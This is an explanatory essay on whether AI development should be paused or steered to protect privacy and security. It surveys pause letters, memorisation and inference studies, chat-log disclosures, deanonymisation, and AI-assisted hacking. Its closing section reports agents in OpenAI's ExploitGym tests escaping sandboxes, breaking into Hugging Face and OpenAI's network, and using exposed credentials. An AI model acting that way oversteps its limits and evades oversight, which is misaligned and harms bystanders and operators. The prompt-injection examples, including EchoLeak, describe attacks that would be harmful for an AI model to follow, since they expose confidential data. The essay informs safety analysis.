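# Should AI be slowed to protect privacy and security, or steered under human control?

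## What is the choice between slowing AI and steering it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from large collections of data, much of it by or about people, and they now answer questions, write software and carry out tasks online. They can expose personal information, and attackers can use or trick them to break into other people's computers. Companies, governments and campaigners disagree about how to reduce these risks. Some want AI development paused or slowed until safeguards catch up. Others want it to continue at full speed under rules, technical limits and human oversight, in which a person can understand, correct, override or stop the system.

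Hardly anyone in this dispute wants to stop all work on AI or leave it without limits. Most proposals concern one activity, such as training the largest models, so it helps to know how a model is made before asking what a halt would stop.

### How developers make a model and put it to use

The model is the part of an AI system that learns. It is a network of simple processing units with many numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly so that the model makes fewer mistakes.

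The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data, including an immense number of examples from across the internet. Personal information enters the data at this stage, and careful filtering can remove some of it. In pre-training, developers train a model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no specific purpose. In post-training, they refine it on narrower datasets, rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. They then build the model into a system that people can use. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters, web access and links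 to other applications. After that, they deploy the system, and they monitor and update it for as long as it runs.

Here, development means building and training a model, and deployment means putting it to use. Stopping one does not stop the other. If a government banned new training runs, every chatbot already on sale would keep working, with whatever faults it has. If it banned new releases instead, developers could still train stronger models and use them in-house. The report counts such internal use as deployment and notes that outsiders know very little about it.

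How a company releases a model also affects this choice. A developer that keeps the weights to itself can change, restrict or withdraw the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Nobody can recall the copies already in circulation, so an order to halt would not remove them.

### Privacy and security

Privacy is a person's control over who has information about them and what others do with it. Security is the protection of systems and people from attack or damage. People often mention the two together because a single breach can violate both.

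Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as answer questions, and gives it access to the clinic's email and patient files. An attacker emails the clinic a message with a hidden command to forward the file of every patient treated for depression. The agent mistakes this text for a legitimate instruction and sends the files. Specialists call this weakness prompt injection. Here it causes a security failure, because an outsider took control of the agent, and a privacy failure, because strangers learned which patients had been treated for depression.

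Privacy and security can each fail without the other. If the clinic had sold the same files to an AI developer without asking its patients, the patients would have lost control of their records without any break-in. If the attacker had only frozen the appointment system, security would have failed without exposing any private information. These failures need different remedies. Better engineering can block the hidden instruction, but it can't stop a sale that the clinic's managers want to make. Preventing the sale requires a rule about what the clinic may do with patients' data.

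### Three questions about any stop

A halt, also called a pause or moratorium, stops an activity for a fixed time or until a condition is met. A slowdown, or pacing, deliberately lowers the rate of development so that safeguards can keep up. Steering uses rules, design and oversight to shape what AI systems do and how people use them, without changing the rate of progress.

Proposals are seldom labeled correctly as slowing or steering, so it is safer to ask what stops, who decides, and what ends the stop. The table applies these questions to one real case, listed first, and three invented ones. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced the real one, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his announcement.

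| Example | What stops | Who decides | What ends the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays pre-training its next model | A training run | The company | Time (at least six weeks, to January 2027), which the company is using to improve security and alignment |
| A government keeps a new model off the market | A release | The government | The model passes outside tests |
| An email provider switches off its AI agent's power to send messages | A feature | The company | Engineers fix a prompt-injection flaw |
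| A privacy regulator forbids training on users' private messages | A use of data | The regulator | The company obtains valid consent |

(Alignment, in the first row, is the work of making a model reliably pursue what its developers intend.)

The last column usually gets too little attention. A stop with an end date ends on that date even if nobody has fixed anything, while a stop with a condition can last forever if nobody can meet the condition or nobody is responsible for judging whether it has been met. Who decides on the stop also matters politically. A company can reverse its own decision at any time, and its rivals need not follow it, whereas a government's order binds everyone within its jurisdiction but nobody outside it.

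A slowdown is less clear-cut, because no single activity has to stop for good. It sets a lower rate, or adds waiting periods and checks, until safeguards catch up. Steering mostly has no end date, because its rules apply for as long as people use the product.

### Where the positions overlap

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the best-known call for a slowdown, Amodei (2026) wants companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, but writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. This outside evaluation is a form of steering, and a company could allow it without slowing down.

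The sequel argues more strongly both against stopping and for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and a sentence later says that developers need to steer in the right direction and also slow down enough to do it safely. The same essay announces the six-week delay in the table. Under the three questions, that delay counts as a halt because one company stopped one training run for a set minimum time. Amodei evidently rejects stopping AI development as a whole, which still allows for stopping parts of it.

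Regulators work on even smaller pieces. A data protection authority, the public body that enforces privacy law, may ban one use of data but allow the product. The company's engineers would see the ban in the table's last row as a halt, because they would have to stop doing something, while users might not notice it. For the field as a whole, the ban would be steering, because AI would keep improving at much the same rate. So two people can agree on every fact about such an order and still disagree about whether it "stops AI".

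People still disagree about whether policy should control the pace of AI progress. ITPro's *What would pausing AI development actually achieve?* presented both views in 2023. Mark Rodseth, a technology executive, thought a pause would create "a breathing space" in which to write policy, though he doubted that six months would be nearly enough. Greg Benson, a computer scientist, thought a pause was virtually impossible because individuals could already build and run their own language models. He proposed restricting which industries and applications may use them.

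### From the pause letter of 2023 to the calls of 2026

Both men were responding to *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter appeared on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories did not agree to it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

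The open letter's request was narrower than its reputation suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explains that products already on the market could stay there and most research could continue. The request was aimed at the few companies able to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. That same week, a separate group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, targeted deployment by asking the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. The letter also proposed steering AI through new regulators, audits, liability for harm, and watermarks on synthetic content. The dangers it listed ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to loss of control over civilisation, but did not include privacy.

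One weakness in the design of the pause was that six months was too short for its purpose. The organisers conceded that the governance work they wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". They also used the short length to reassure critics that other countries would not have time to catch up.

The other weak point was the threshold. The organisers suggested measuring "more powerful than GPT-4" by compute, the processing power used in a training run. Training compute was a fair proxy in 2023 but is a poorer one now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of the gains since January 2025 to post-training and to extra compute at the time of use. Developers can also train a small model cheaply on the outputs of a stronger one, which spreads existing abilities even if it does not extend them. A halt on only the biggest pre-training runs would not cover any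 of these methods.

Critics at the time objected to the six-month pause for opposite reasons. *Should AI Development Be Stopped?* (Silk, 2023) recounts that the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it far too short and wanted an international treaty to end the development of powerful AI, backed by military force if necessary. Silk found the warnings about losing control "hopelessly vague" and pointed to existing harms, such as biased policing software. But he allowed that legal reform takes years, which might be a reason to slow down.

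No general pause followed. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded that the organisers had failed to get a pause but might be winning over public opinion in the longer term. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, observed that GPT-5, more or less the only thing the letter would have stopped, did seem to be on hold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Senate in May 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months. But Altman had also said in April that no such training was under way when the letter appeared, so the delay looks like OpenAI's own timetable and is poor evidence that the letter worked.

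Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, has offered a different way to judge the pause letter, saying in Semafor's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that his key goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He said this after the pause had failed to happen, which is a reason for some caution, but the discussion did spread. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists congressional hearings, White House meetings and a tougher draft of the European Union's AI law. Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained there of "lots of photo opportunities" and no new laws.

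Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote on the letter's first anniversary that companies had, if anything, sped up. He could also point to a US executive order that required developers to share safety test results with the government, a declaration by 28 countries at Bletchley Park in England, and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused; the AI Act, for example, had been in the works since 2021. The letter had called for a halt, but all three measures were forms of steering.

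The institute's next big appeal, the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, replaced the fixed time period with demanding conditions. It called for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. More than 134,000 people have signed.

In 2026 the call to slow AI came from inside the industry. In July employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a letter, quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026), saying that society may need "the option to buy time". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September, within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace. But *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their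 companies could not ensure safety on their own.

Amodei, who set off the September endorsements, still thinks the 2023 pause "made little sense back then" because he doubts anyone could have made much use of the extra time. He argues that the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying them for alignment risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models give researchers a great deal to work on. His argument is plausible for alignment but does not apply to privacy. The models of 2023 were already advanced enough to cause privacy problems, and in March of that year Italy's data protection authority ordered a stop to ChatGPT's use of Italians' data.

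## How does AI harm privacy, and would more time help?

AI harms privacy in at least five ways. Models memorise personal details from their training data, and they can infer traits that people never stated. Companies keep records of what users type. AI agents read private accounts, and automation makes people easy to identify and follow. Slower development would help where the harm grows with the models' abilities, or where it gave developers time to finish a safeguard before releasing a product. It would do little about data that companies already hold and models that people already use.

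### Training data that a model can repeat

The web pages that developers collect contain names, addresses, phone numbers and old forum posts. People lose some control over their information as soon as a developer copies it, whatever the model later does with it.

Memorisation also harms privacy. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, mostly by picking up general patterns. Some strings, such as an unusual email address, follow no pattern, so the model can predict them only by encoding them in its weights. Anyone who finds the right prompt can then extract them. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a simple case with GPT-J, a small model from 2021 whose training data included emails from Enron, a bankrupt US energy company. The researchers prompted it 5,000 times with an email header that had no sender, recipient or subject. On average, its replies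 contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails.

Post-training makes newer models less likely to give out such details. The models may still contain them, as Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) showed with three open-weight models in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*. They chose 200 real Enron email addresses that nobody could guess from the owner's name, and asked each model for them. Then they trained the models further on 1,052 factual questions that contained no email addresses, rewarding correct answers. Afterwards they asked for the addresses again, and also asked the models to list any Enron addresses they could.

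| Model (parameters) | Addresses recovered by name, of 200: before | After | Real addresses listed unprompted: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (8 billion) | 1 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion) | 10 | 27 | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion) | 31 | 74 | 50 | 83 |

The models never produced any of the 100 addresses that the researchers had made up as decoys, so they were not inventing plausible addresses. General knowledge scores held steady, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused exactly as often as before. A developer who checked only abilities and refusals before a release would have missed the leak. The extra training may not be as harmless as it sounds, because it rewarded recalling obscure facts, including at least one little-known person's birthday, which is fairly similar to recalling an address.

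Other researchers think the danger of memorisation is overstated. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models in 32 languages and found that extraction nearly always succeeded only when the prompt already gave away most of the answer. For example, a prompt with a person's name and employer makes a standard work address easy to guess. Without such cues, recovery fell to almost nothing. But their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and Zhang and Mireshghallah still found leakage after removing the guessable addresses, most of it in the largest model they tested. Both results can hold, because people have copied and shared the Enron emails for two decades, so models have probably seen those addresses far more often than an ordinary person's.

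The case for more time is that the largest models leak the most and the usual tests miss it. With a few extra months, a developer could test for extraction before release, or remove personal details before pre-training, when that is easiest. But anyone can already download all three of these models and give them the same extra training, and delaying the next model would not change that. A delay would not improve the next model either if the developer then trained it on the same data. A rule about what data developers may collect and must remove would work at any pace, so a delay would mainly be useful for giving them time to comply with such a rule.

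### Traits that people never stated

A model can also expose people who were never in its training data by inferring facts about them from what they write. Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested this in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, using the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message in which a filter found an explicit statement about the writer's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. Then they had an open-weight model, Llama 3.3, infer each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages, and compared its answers with survey responses.

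The results are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and fall both when the model gives someone a wrong label and when it misses someone who belongs in the group. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always choosing the most common answer. For country and gender, the first 5% of a person's messages was typically enough. The country score probably overstates the model's ability, since most Brazilians can be identified by their use of Portuguese and the filter did not target place names or local prices.

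The model's errors were also harmful. It labelled nearly half of the women as men, often because they had asked technical questions, and placed many Pakistani users in the United States or Britain because they wrote fluent English. It did not correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. An advertiser or lender using such guesses would expose some people and misjudge others.

Users who are careful about what they type get limited protection. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, simulated 240 chats between a chatbot and a troubled user. An AI model played the user from a real survey profile and was told to treat personal information as private and keep sensitive matters vague. A second model could still recover 33–41% of each profile's 21 attributes, and all but one of the chats exposed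 at least one sensitive fact about mental health. Long chats were no more revealing than short ones. Real people may hold back differently from a model told to act like them.

General-purpose models can also infer a private location from what a photo shows, according to research reviewed in *Not Where You Think* (2026). Deleting the coordinates stored in the file doesn't prevent this if the street is recognisable.

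Better models will probably infer more. Llama 3.3 had trouble inferring age, and a stronger model might do better, so a slowdown could preserve some privacy for a while. It would also prolong the mistakes about women and older people if companies used the guesses anyway. But a company can already profile its users by country or gender with Llama 3.3, which came out in December 2024. Zaman and Garimella identify a gap in the law, which gives people rights over the data they hand over but much weaker ones over what a company infers from it. A ban on using inferred traits to set prices or choose who sees a job advertisement would cover both old and new models.

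### Chat logs

Many people tell chatbots private things, but the company that runs the chatbot keeps a record. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. In 2025 a US court ordered the company to keep even deleted chats, because The New York Times and other publishers were suing it for copyright infringement and wanted the chats as possible evidence. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order ended on 26 September 2025, but the company still held some chats from April to September.

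The publishers also wanted to read a sample of 20 million conversations, drawn at random from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, but ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the judge refused. A second judge upheld the decision on 5 January 2026, finding that the first had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the value of the evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). The logs are anonymised, but Zaman and Garimella's results suggest how much anonymised logs can still reveal.

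Individual users' chats end up in court too. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026), in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, found 12 cases over two years that cited chatbot logs. In one, a teenager had sued social media companies over his mental health, and the companies' lawyers put his intimate ChatGPT conversations into the public record. In another, a judge ruled that a fraud suspect's questions to the chatbot Claude were not protected as conversations with a lawyer would be. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to authorities in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. Those accounts are a tiny share of its users, but the count leaves out cases where people let police search their phones.

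On 3 December 2026 a judge in California ordered the release of most of the ChatGPT logs of a user who had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, a US law against disclosing users' electronic communications, but failed to show that the law applies to ChatGPT. The appeal to privacy also suited OpenAI's own interests, because survivors and the provincial government are suing the company for negligence and the logs are their evidence.

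Chats can also be disclosed without a court's involvement. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users allege in a proposed class action that outside contractors read millions of conversations without users' consent. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that, in another privacy suit, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had accepted terms allowing it to disclose prompts to third parties.

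When personal data is exposed through an AI tool, it often belongs to someone other than the user. On 1 December 2026 Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, announced closer scrutiny of staff who put citizens' personal data into public AI tools. Its *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026) explains that many companies and public bodies had reported such breaches. Employees had broken their employers' rules by uploading documents or pasting text into forbidden tools, or by putting forbidden data into permitted ones. Most of the organisations had written guidelines and made staff aware of them, but the regulator concluded that this often isn't enough.

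The regulator now also wants technical barriers and checks that they work, such as logging employees' use of AI and inspecting samples. Those logs would create another collection of personal data, this time about staff. The municipality of Kerteminde had already limited its computers to one AI tool and told staff not to enter personal data. The regulator still reminded it to consider technical measures, then closed the case.

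The best argument that a slowdown would help is that if companies introduced new uses of AI more slowly, legislators could settle the rules before people shared so many secrets. Sam Altman himself has called for chats to be protected like talks with a doctor or lawyer. No such protection exists yet, though people have confided in chatbots for four years.

But that argument is about deployment, and it comes late for chatbots, which are already in use. A halt on training would not delete existing logs or keep a clerk from pasting a patient's file into a chatbot. The privacy risk depends on how long the company keeps the text. OpenAI offers some business customers a service that stores nothing, so the preservation order did not affect them.

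Somebody still has to decide which records a company should keep. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers have since asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting chats. The families in Tumbler Ridge would also have a weaker case if the company had erased everything. Extra time does not resolve this conflict between protecting privacy and preserving evidence, but a law that sets retention periods and exceptions could.

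### One inbox, hundreds of people

An AI agent needs access to accounts before it can do much for its user. Meta launched its agent Muse in September 2026, and its suggested uses include answering emails, filling out forms and negotiating for the user, according to *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* by the US privacy group EPIC.

Suppose a teacher connects ten years of email to such an agent. The mailbox holds messages from 400 people, including parents who described a child's diagnosis, a friend going through a divorce, and a sister who forwarded a medical result. The teacher asks the agent to plan a birthday dinner for the sister. The agent searches the mailbox for her name and sends the matching messages, including the medical result, to a model on the provider's servers. The provider may keep a record of the task.

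From that point the sister faces the same risks as a chatbot user. The provider could infer other things about her health, a court could order the record disclosed, and a later model might memorise it if the provider trained on it. She agreed to none of this, and she can't object because she doesn't know the agent exists.

Staying away from agents would not protect her. If one person in twenty connects an inbox to an agent, and each decides independently, the chance that none of her 100 correspondents has done so is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. Health and shopping accounts also expose other people, though fewer. A family medical history describes relatives, and an order history shows who received which gift and where they live.

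Senders have never had full control over their emails, since recipients can forward them and mail providers have scanned them for spam for decades. An agent goes further because it interprets messages to act on them and can combine them with whatever its user's other accounts contain. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December, describes access "on an unprecedented scale" and warns that correspondents probably know nothing about it. Several companies dropped plans to train models on private messages after the regulator objected. This removes one risk to the sister, but the agent can still read her medical result.

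Of the five harms, a delay could help most with this one, because most of the exposure hasn't happened yet and nobody can undo it once it does. If companies kept their agents out of inboxes until the agents could open only the messages a task requires, the sister's result might never leave the mailbox. But that would mean halting one feature, and slowing training would not change the teacher's agent.

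The case for rules is that the Irish regulator obtained its commitments within weeks, without delaying any model. This is a good argument for rules on training. A consent rule would be hard to apply to the agent's reading, because the teacher can hardly ask 400 people for permission. Limits on what the agent may open and what the provider may keep look more workable, and companies could build them before they offer the feature more widely.

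### Cheaper surveillance

Skilled investigators could always identify some anonymous writers by comparing small clues, but it took hours per person, so hardly anyone did it to ordinary people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do this work for $1 to $4 per profile. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their real identities, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave an agent web access and a summary of each person's posts. The agent correctly named 226 (67%), and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. People who had tried to stay anonymous would be harder to find. Even so, at these prices a search for 10,000 people would cost $10,000 to $40,000, which a small company could afford.

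AI models can identify the speaker in a text even after names are removed. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 fictional interviews based on public information about real people, and asked models with web search to identify the speakers. The five best set-ups each succeeded in 47–48% of cases. The researchers then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that models could identify. At least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them. Telling the models to respect privacy made them give far fewer names, but in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search, so anyone with access to the search records could see it.

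Face recognition could identify people from photographs before these agents could do so from text. The software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and looks for the closest match in a database, so a camera image can lead to a name in seconds. By early 2020, the US company Clearview AI had collected about three billion pictures from the web and sold searches to police forces. That was almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, and a halt on frontier models would not have affected Clearview's specialised software. The company could identify people because it had collected their photographs, and a law on biometric data can forbid such collection.

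The argument for slowing down is stronger for text, because the cost of investigating people used to protect them, and each generation of models tends to lower it. Lermen and colleagues stress that their agents use the same clues a human investigator would and are just cheaper. A few years' delay would give forums time to restrict bulk downloads. It would also give users, who wrote their posts when nobody could search them this way, time to delete old accounts.

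It may be too late for that as well. Two of the five best set-ups in Wen and Li's test used open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. A privacy law can stop an employer or an advertiser from running such searches, because they can be found and penalised, but it will not deter a stalker who has already downloaded a model and doesn't need a newer one. For structured records, such as lists of film ratings, Lermen and colleagues note that the only defence that generally worked was not to publish them. They suggest reconsidering the publication of ordinary text too, but concede that this text is what makes online communities worth having.

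## How does AI harm security, and would more time help?

AI contributes to attacks on computer systems in three ways. Criminals and spies use it to carry out attacks, outsiders trick other people's AI systems, and AI agents sometimes break into systems without being told to.

More time would help with some of these harms more than others. Existing models are good enough for nearly all the attacks that the authorities have described, so a delay would mainly hold off worse attacks. It could do less about agents being tricked, because that fault is in products already on sale. A slower pace could help most with the agents that developers are still testing, but only if it applied inside the companies as well as to their releases.

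### Old weaknesses, found faster

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that helps organisations defend their computers, announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers use software written for specialists who test a company's defences with the company's permission. They connect it to a cheap open-weight model, or to a commercial model through an illegal reseller. The model then tries one possible weakness after another and learns from its failures. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

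Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026) covers a further FBI warning, on 5 December, that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. AI is so far only suspected of playing a part in many of these breaches, and a single break-in at a shared supplier can lead many companies to file reports.

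The NCSC does not think AI has given attackers new methods. It noted that the weaknesses under attack were all familiar and that the tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. But attackers can now search more easily and thoroughly, and can find in minutes a forgotten access key that might have gone unnoticed for years. The agency added that ordinary good practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The tools are also noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily, although later versions may be stealthier. The NCSC can only judge the attacks it knows about, and it is least likely to know about the quietest ones.

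Even if good practice is enough, many organisations haven't adopted it, despite warnings. In 2025 the NCSC forecast that AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes by 2027. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform attack and defence within months. A slowdown would give these organisations more time, but they didn't use the time they already had, so it may not help unless someone also requires them to act.

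Nor would a halt on training reduce the attacks under way, because the attackers already have their models.

### The race between finding and fixing

AI also finds unknown software flaws, which helps whoever acts on them first. By mid-November, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck, the security company that keeps the count, attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

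The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has held steady at 1.4%, but the total number of flaws has doubled. On these figures, attackers exploited fewer than 700 of the flaws recorded in 2025 and have exploited about 1,400 of those recorded in 2026. The count doesn't measure harm very well and could overstate or understate it, since attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.

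Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in early November that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system used on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in the previous month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC's statement about a marked rise in attacks came three weeks later. Both accounts can be true, because the attacks in the later statement relied on familiar weaknesses rather than newly discovered ones.

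Attackers can still exploit a software flaw after a fix is published, because users take time to install it. If a hospital installs updates every 30 days and a fix comes out just after one round, the hospital will not install it for another 30 days. In the meantime, attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong. If they need 20 days to build a working attack, the hospital is exposed for 10 days, but if AI cuts their work to 2 days, the exposure grows to 28. A pause in AI progress would keep the exposure from growing further but would not shorten it, while installing the fix within a day would eliminate it.

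Hospital staff test updates before installing them because an update can stop a scanner or a prescription system from working. Attackers don't have this worry. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, made a related point in September about why attackers can use AI more freely (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). He began with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. A better model can solve a technical problem overnight, but a hospital board still has to agree to pay for new equipment or accept an afternoon without scans.

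If Chismon is right that AI favours attackers for now, delaying stronger models favours defenders, because the next model would help attackers more. The newest evidence makes this argument more urgent. A week after its November statement, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The test was a simulated network in which the testers had planted no flaw for the models to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC advised connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes within hours.

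The attacks of autumn 2026 are poor evidence of what attackers could do with the newest models. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, and a slowdown at the frontier might delay attackers from downloading comparable models. Defenders would need that time to fix flaws, since Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws shows that maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. But a slowdown would help less if it also kept better models from the people making the repairs.

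### Instructions from a stranger

An attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't need a powerful model, because the attack uses the victim's. In the example at the start, the hidden command in the email to the clinic worked because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request, and any fetched material, such as an email or a web page, as one sequence of text. Developers mark which part is which and train the model to ignore commands in the fetched part. This makes the model less likely to follow an attacker's command, but nothing in its design rules that out.

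Programmers had a similar problem with databases, where an attacker could type a command into a form that asked for a name. They largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treated a name as a command. Nobody has found an equally dependable separation for language models, which have to interpret the fetched text to be useful.

The danger also depends on what else the system can do. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in 2025 that data theft becomes possible when an agent can access private data, reads text that strangers can write, and can send information out. An email assistant normally does all three.

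Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents, had a weakness of this kind. Researchers at Aim Security discovered it in January 2025 and later named it EchoLeak. An outsider could email an employee an ordinary-looking message containing instructions for the assistant. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the message, follow the instructions and send confidential material to the outsider. The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the email. Microsoft fixed the fault by May and said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak therefore shows that such a theft was possible, but not how often similar attacks succeed.

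Customers kept using Copilot during the months before the fix. Microsoft could have protected them at once by cutting off the assistant's access to messages from outside, though this would have made the product less useful. A halt on training new models would not have helped them. Such a halt might even do harm, because developers train newer models to resist such tricks better, though they also tend to give those models access to more accounts, which gives attackers more to steal.

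A ban on these features until developers fix prompt injection might never end. The NCSC warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to prevent it completely. Companies could meet a condition that limits how much damage a tricked agent can do, which depends on its permissions. Delaying a risky feature helps defenders against this kind of harm, but delaying a model does little.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

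Prompt injection has a human attacker behind it, but in July 2026 AI agents attacked a company without a human attacker behind them. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It ran them without some of the safeguards that its public products have, so that it could measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately in test environments without internet access, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

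An internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale that month, was also involved. The sequence of events below comes mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
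| 4–8 July | The agents' activity causes an outage. OpenAI's security staff rebuild the affected service, and the tests resume |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 13–19 July | Agents break further into OpenAI's own research network |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
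| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and says so publicly |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. By then, OpenAI had gone days without knowing what its agents had done (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The damage was limited. Hugging Face's first announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, the passwords and keys that its services use. The company found no sign that the intruder had altered the models and datasets it offers to the public. Staff had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and they advised users to change their access keys as a precaution. OpenAI later added that GPT-5.6 Sol agents had copied some private test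 data into a public dataset.

The attack also drew in bystanders. The agents used an unsecured system run by a customer of the cloud company Modal as a base for the attack. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models used login details they found exposed online to enter four accounts, each on a different outside service. The models relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read the other two. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

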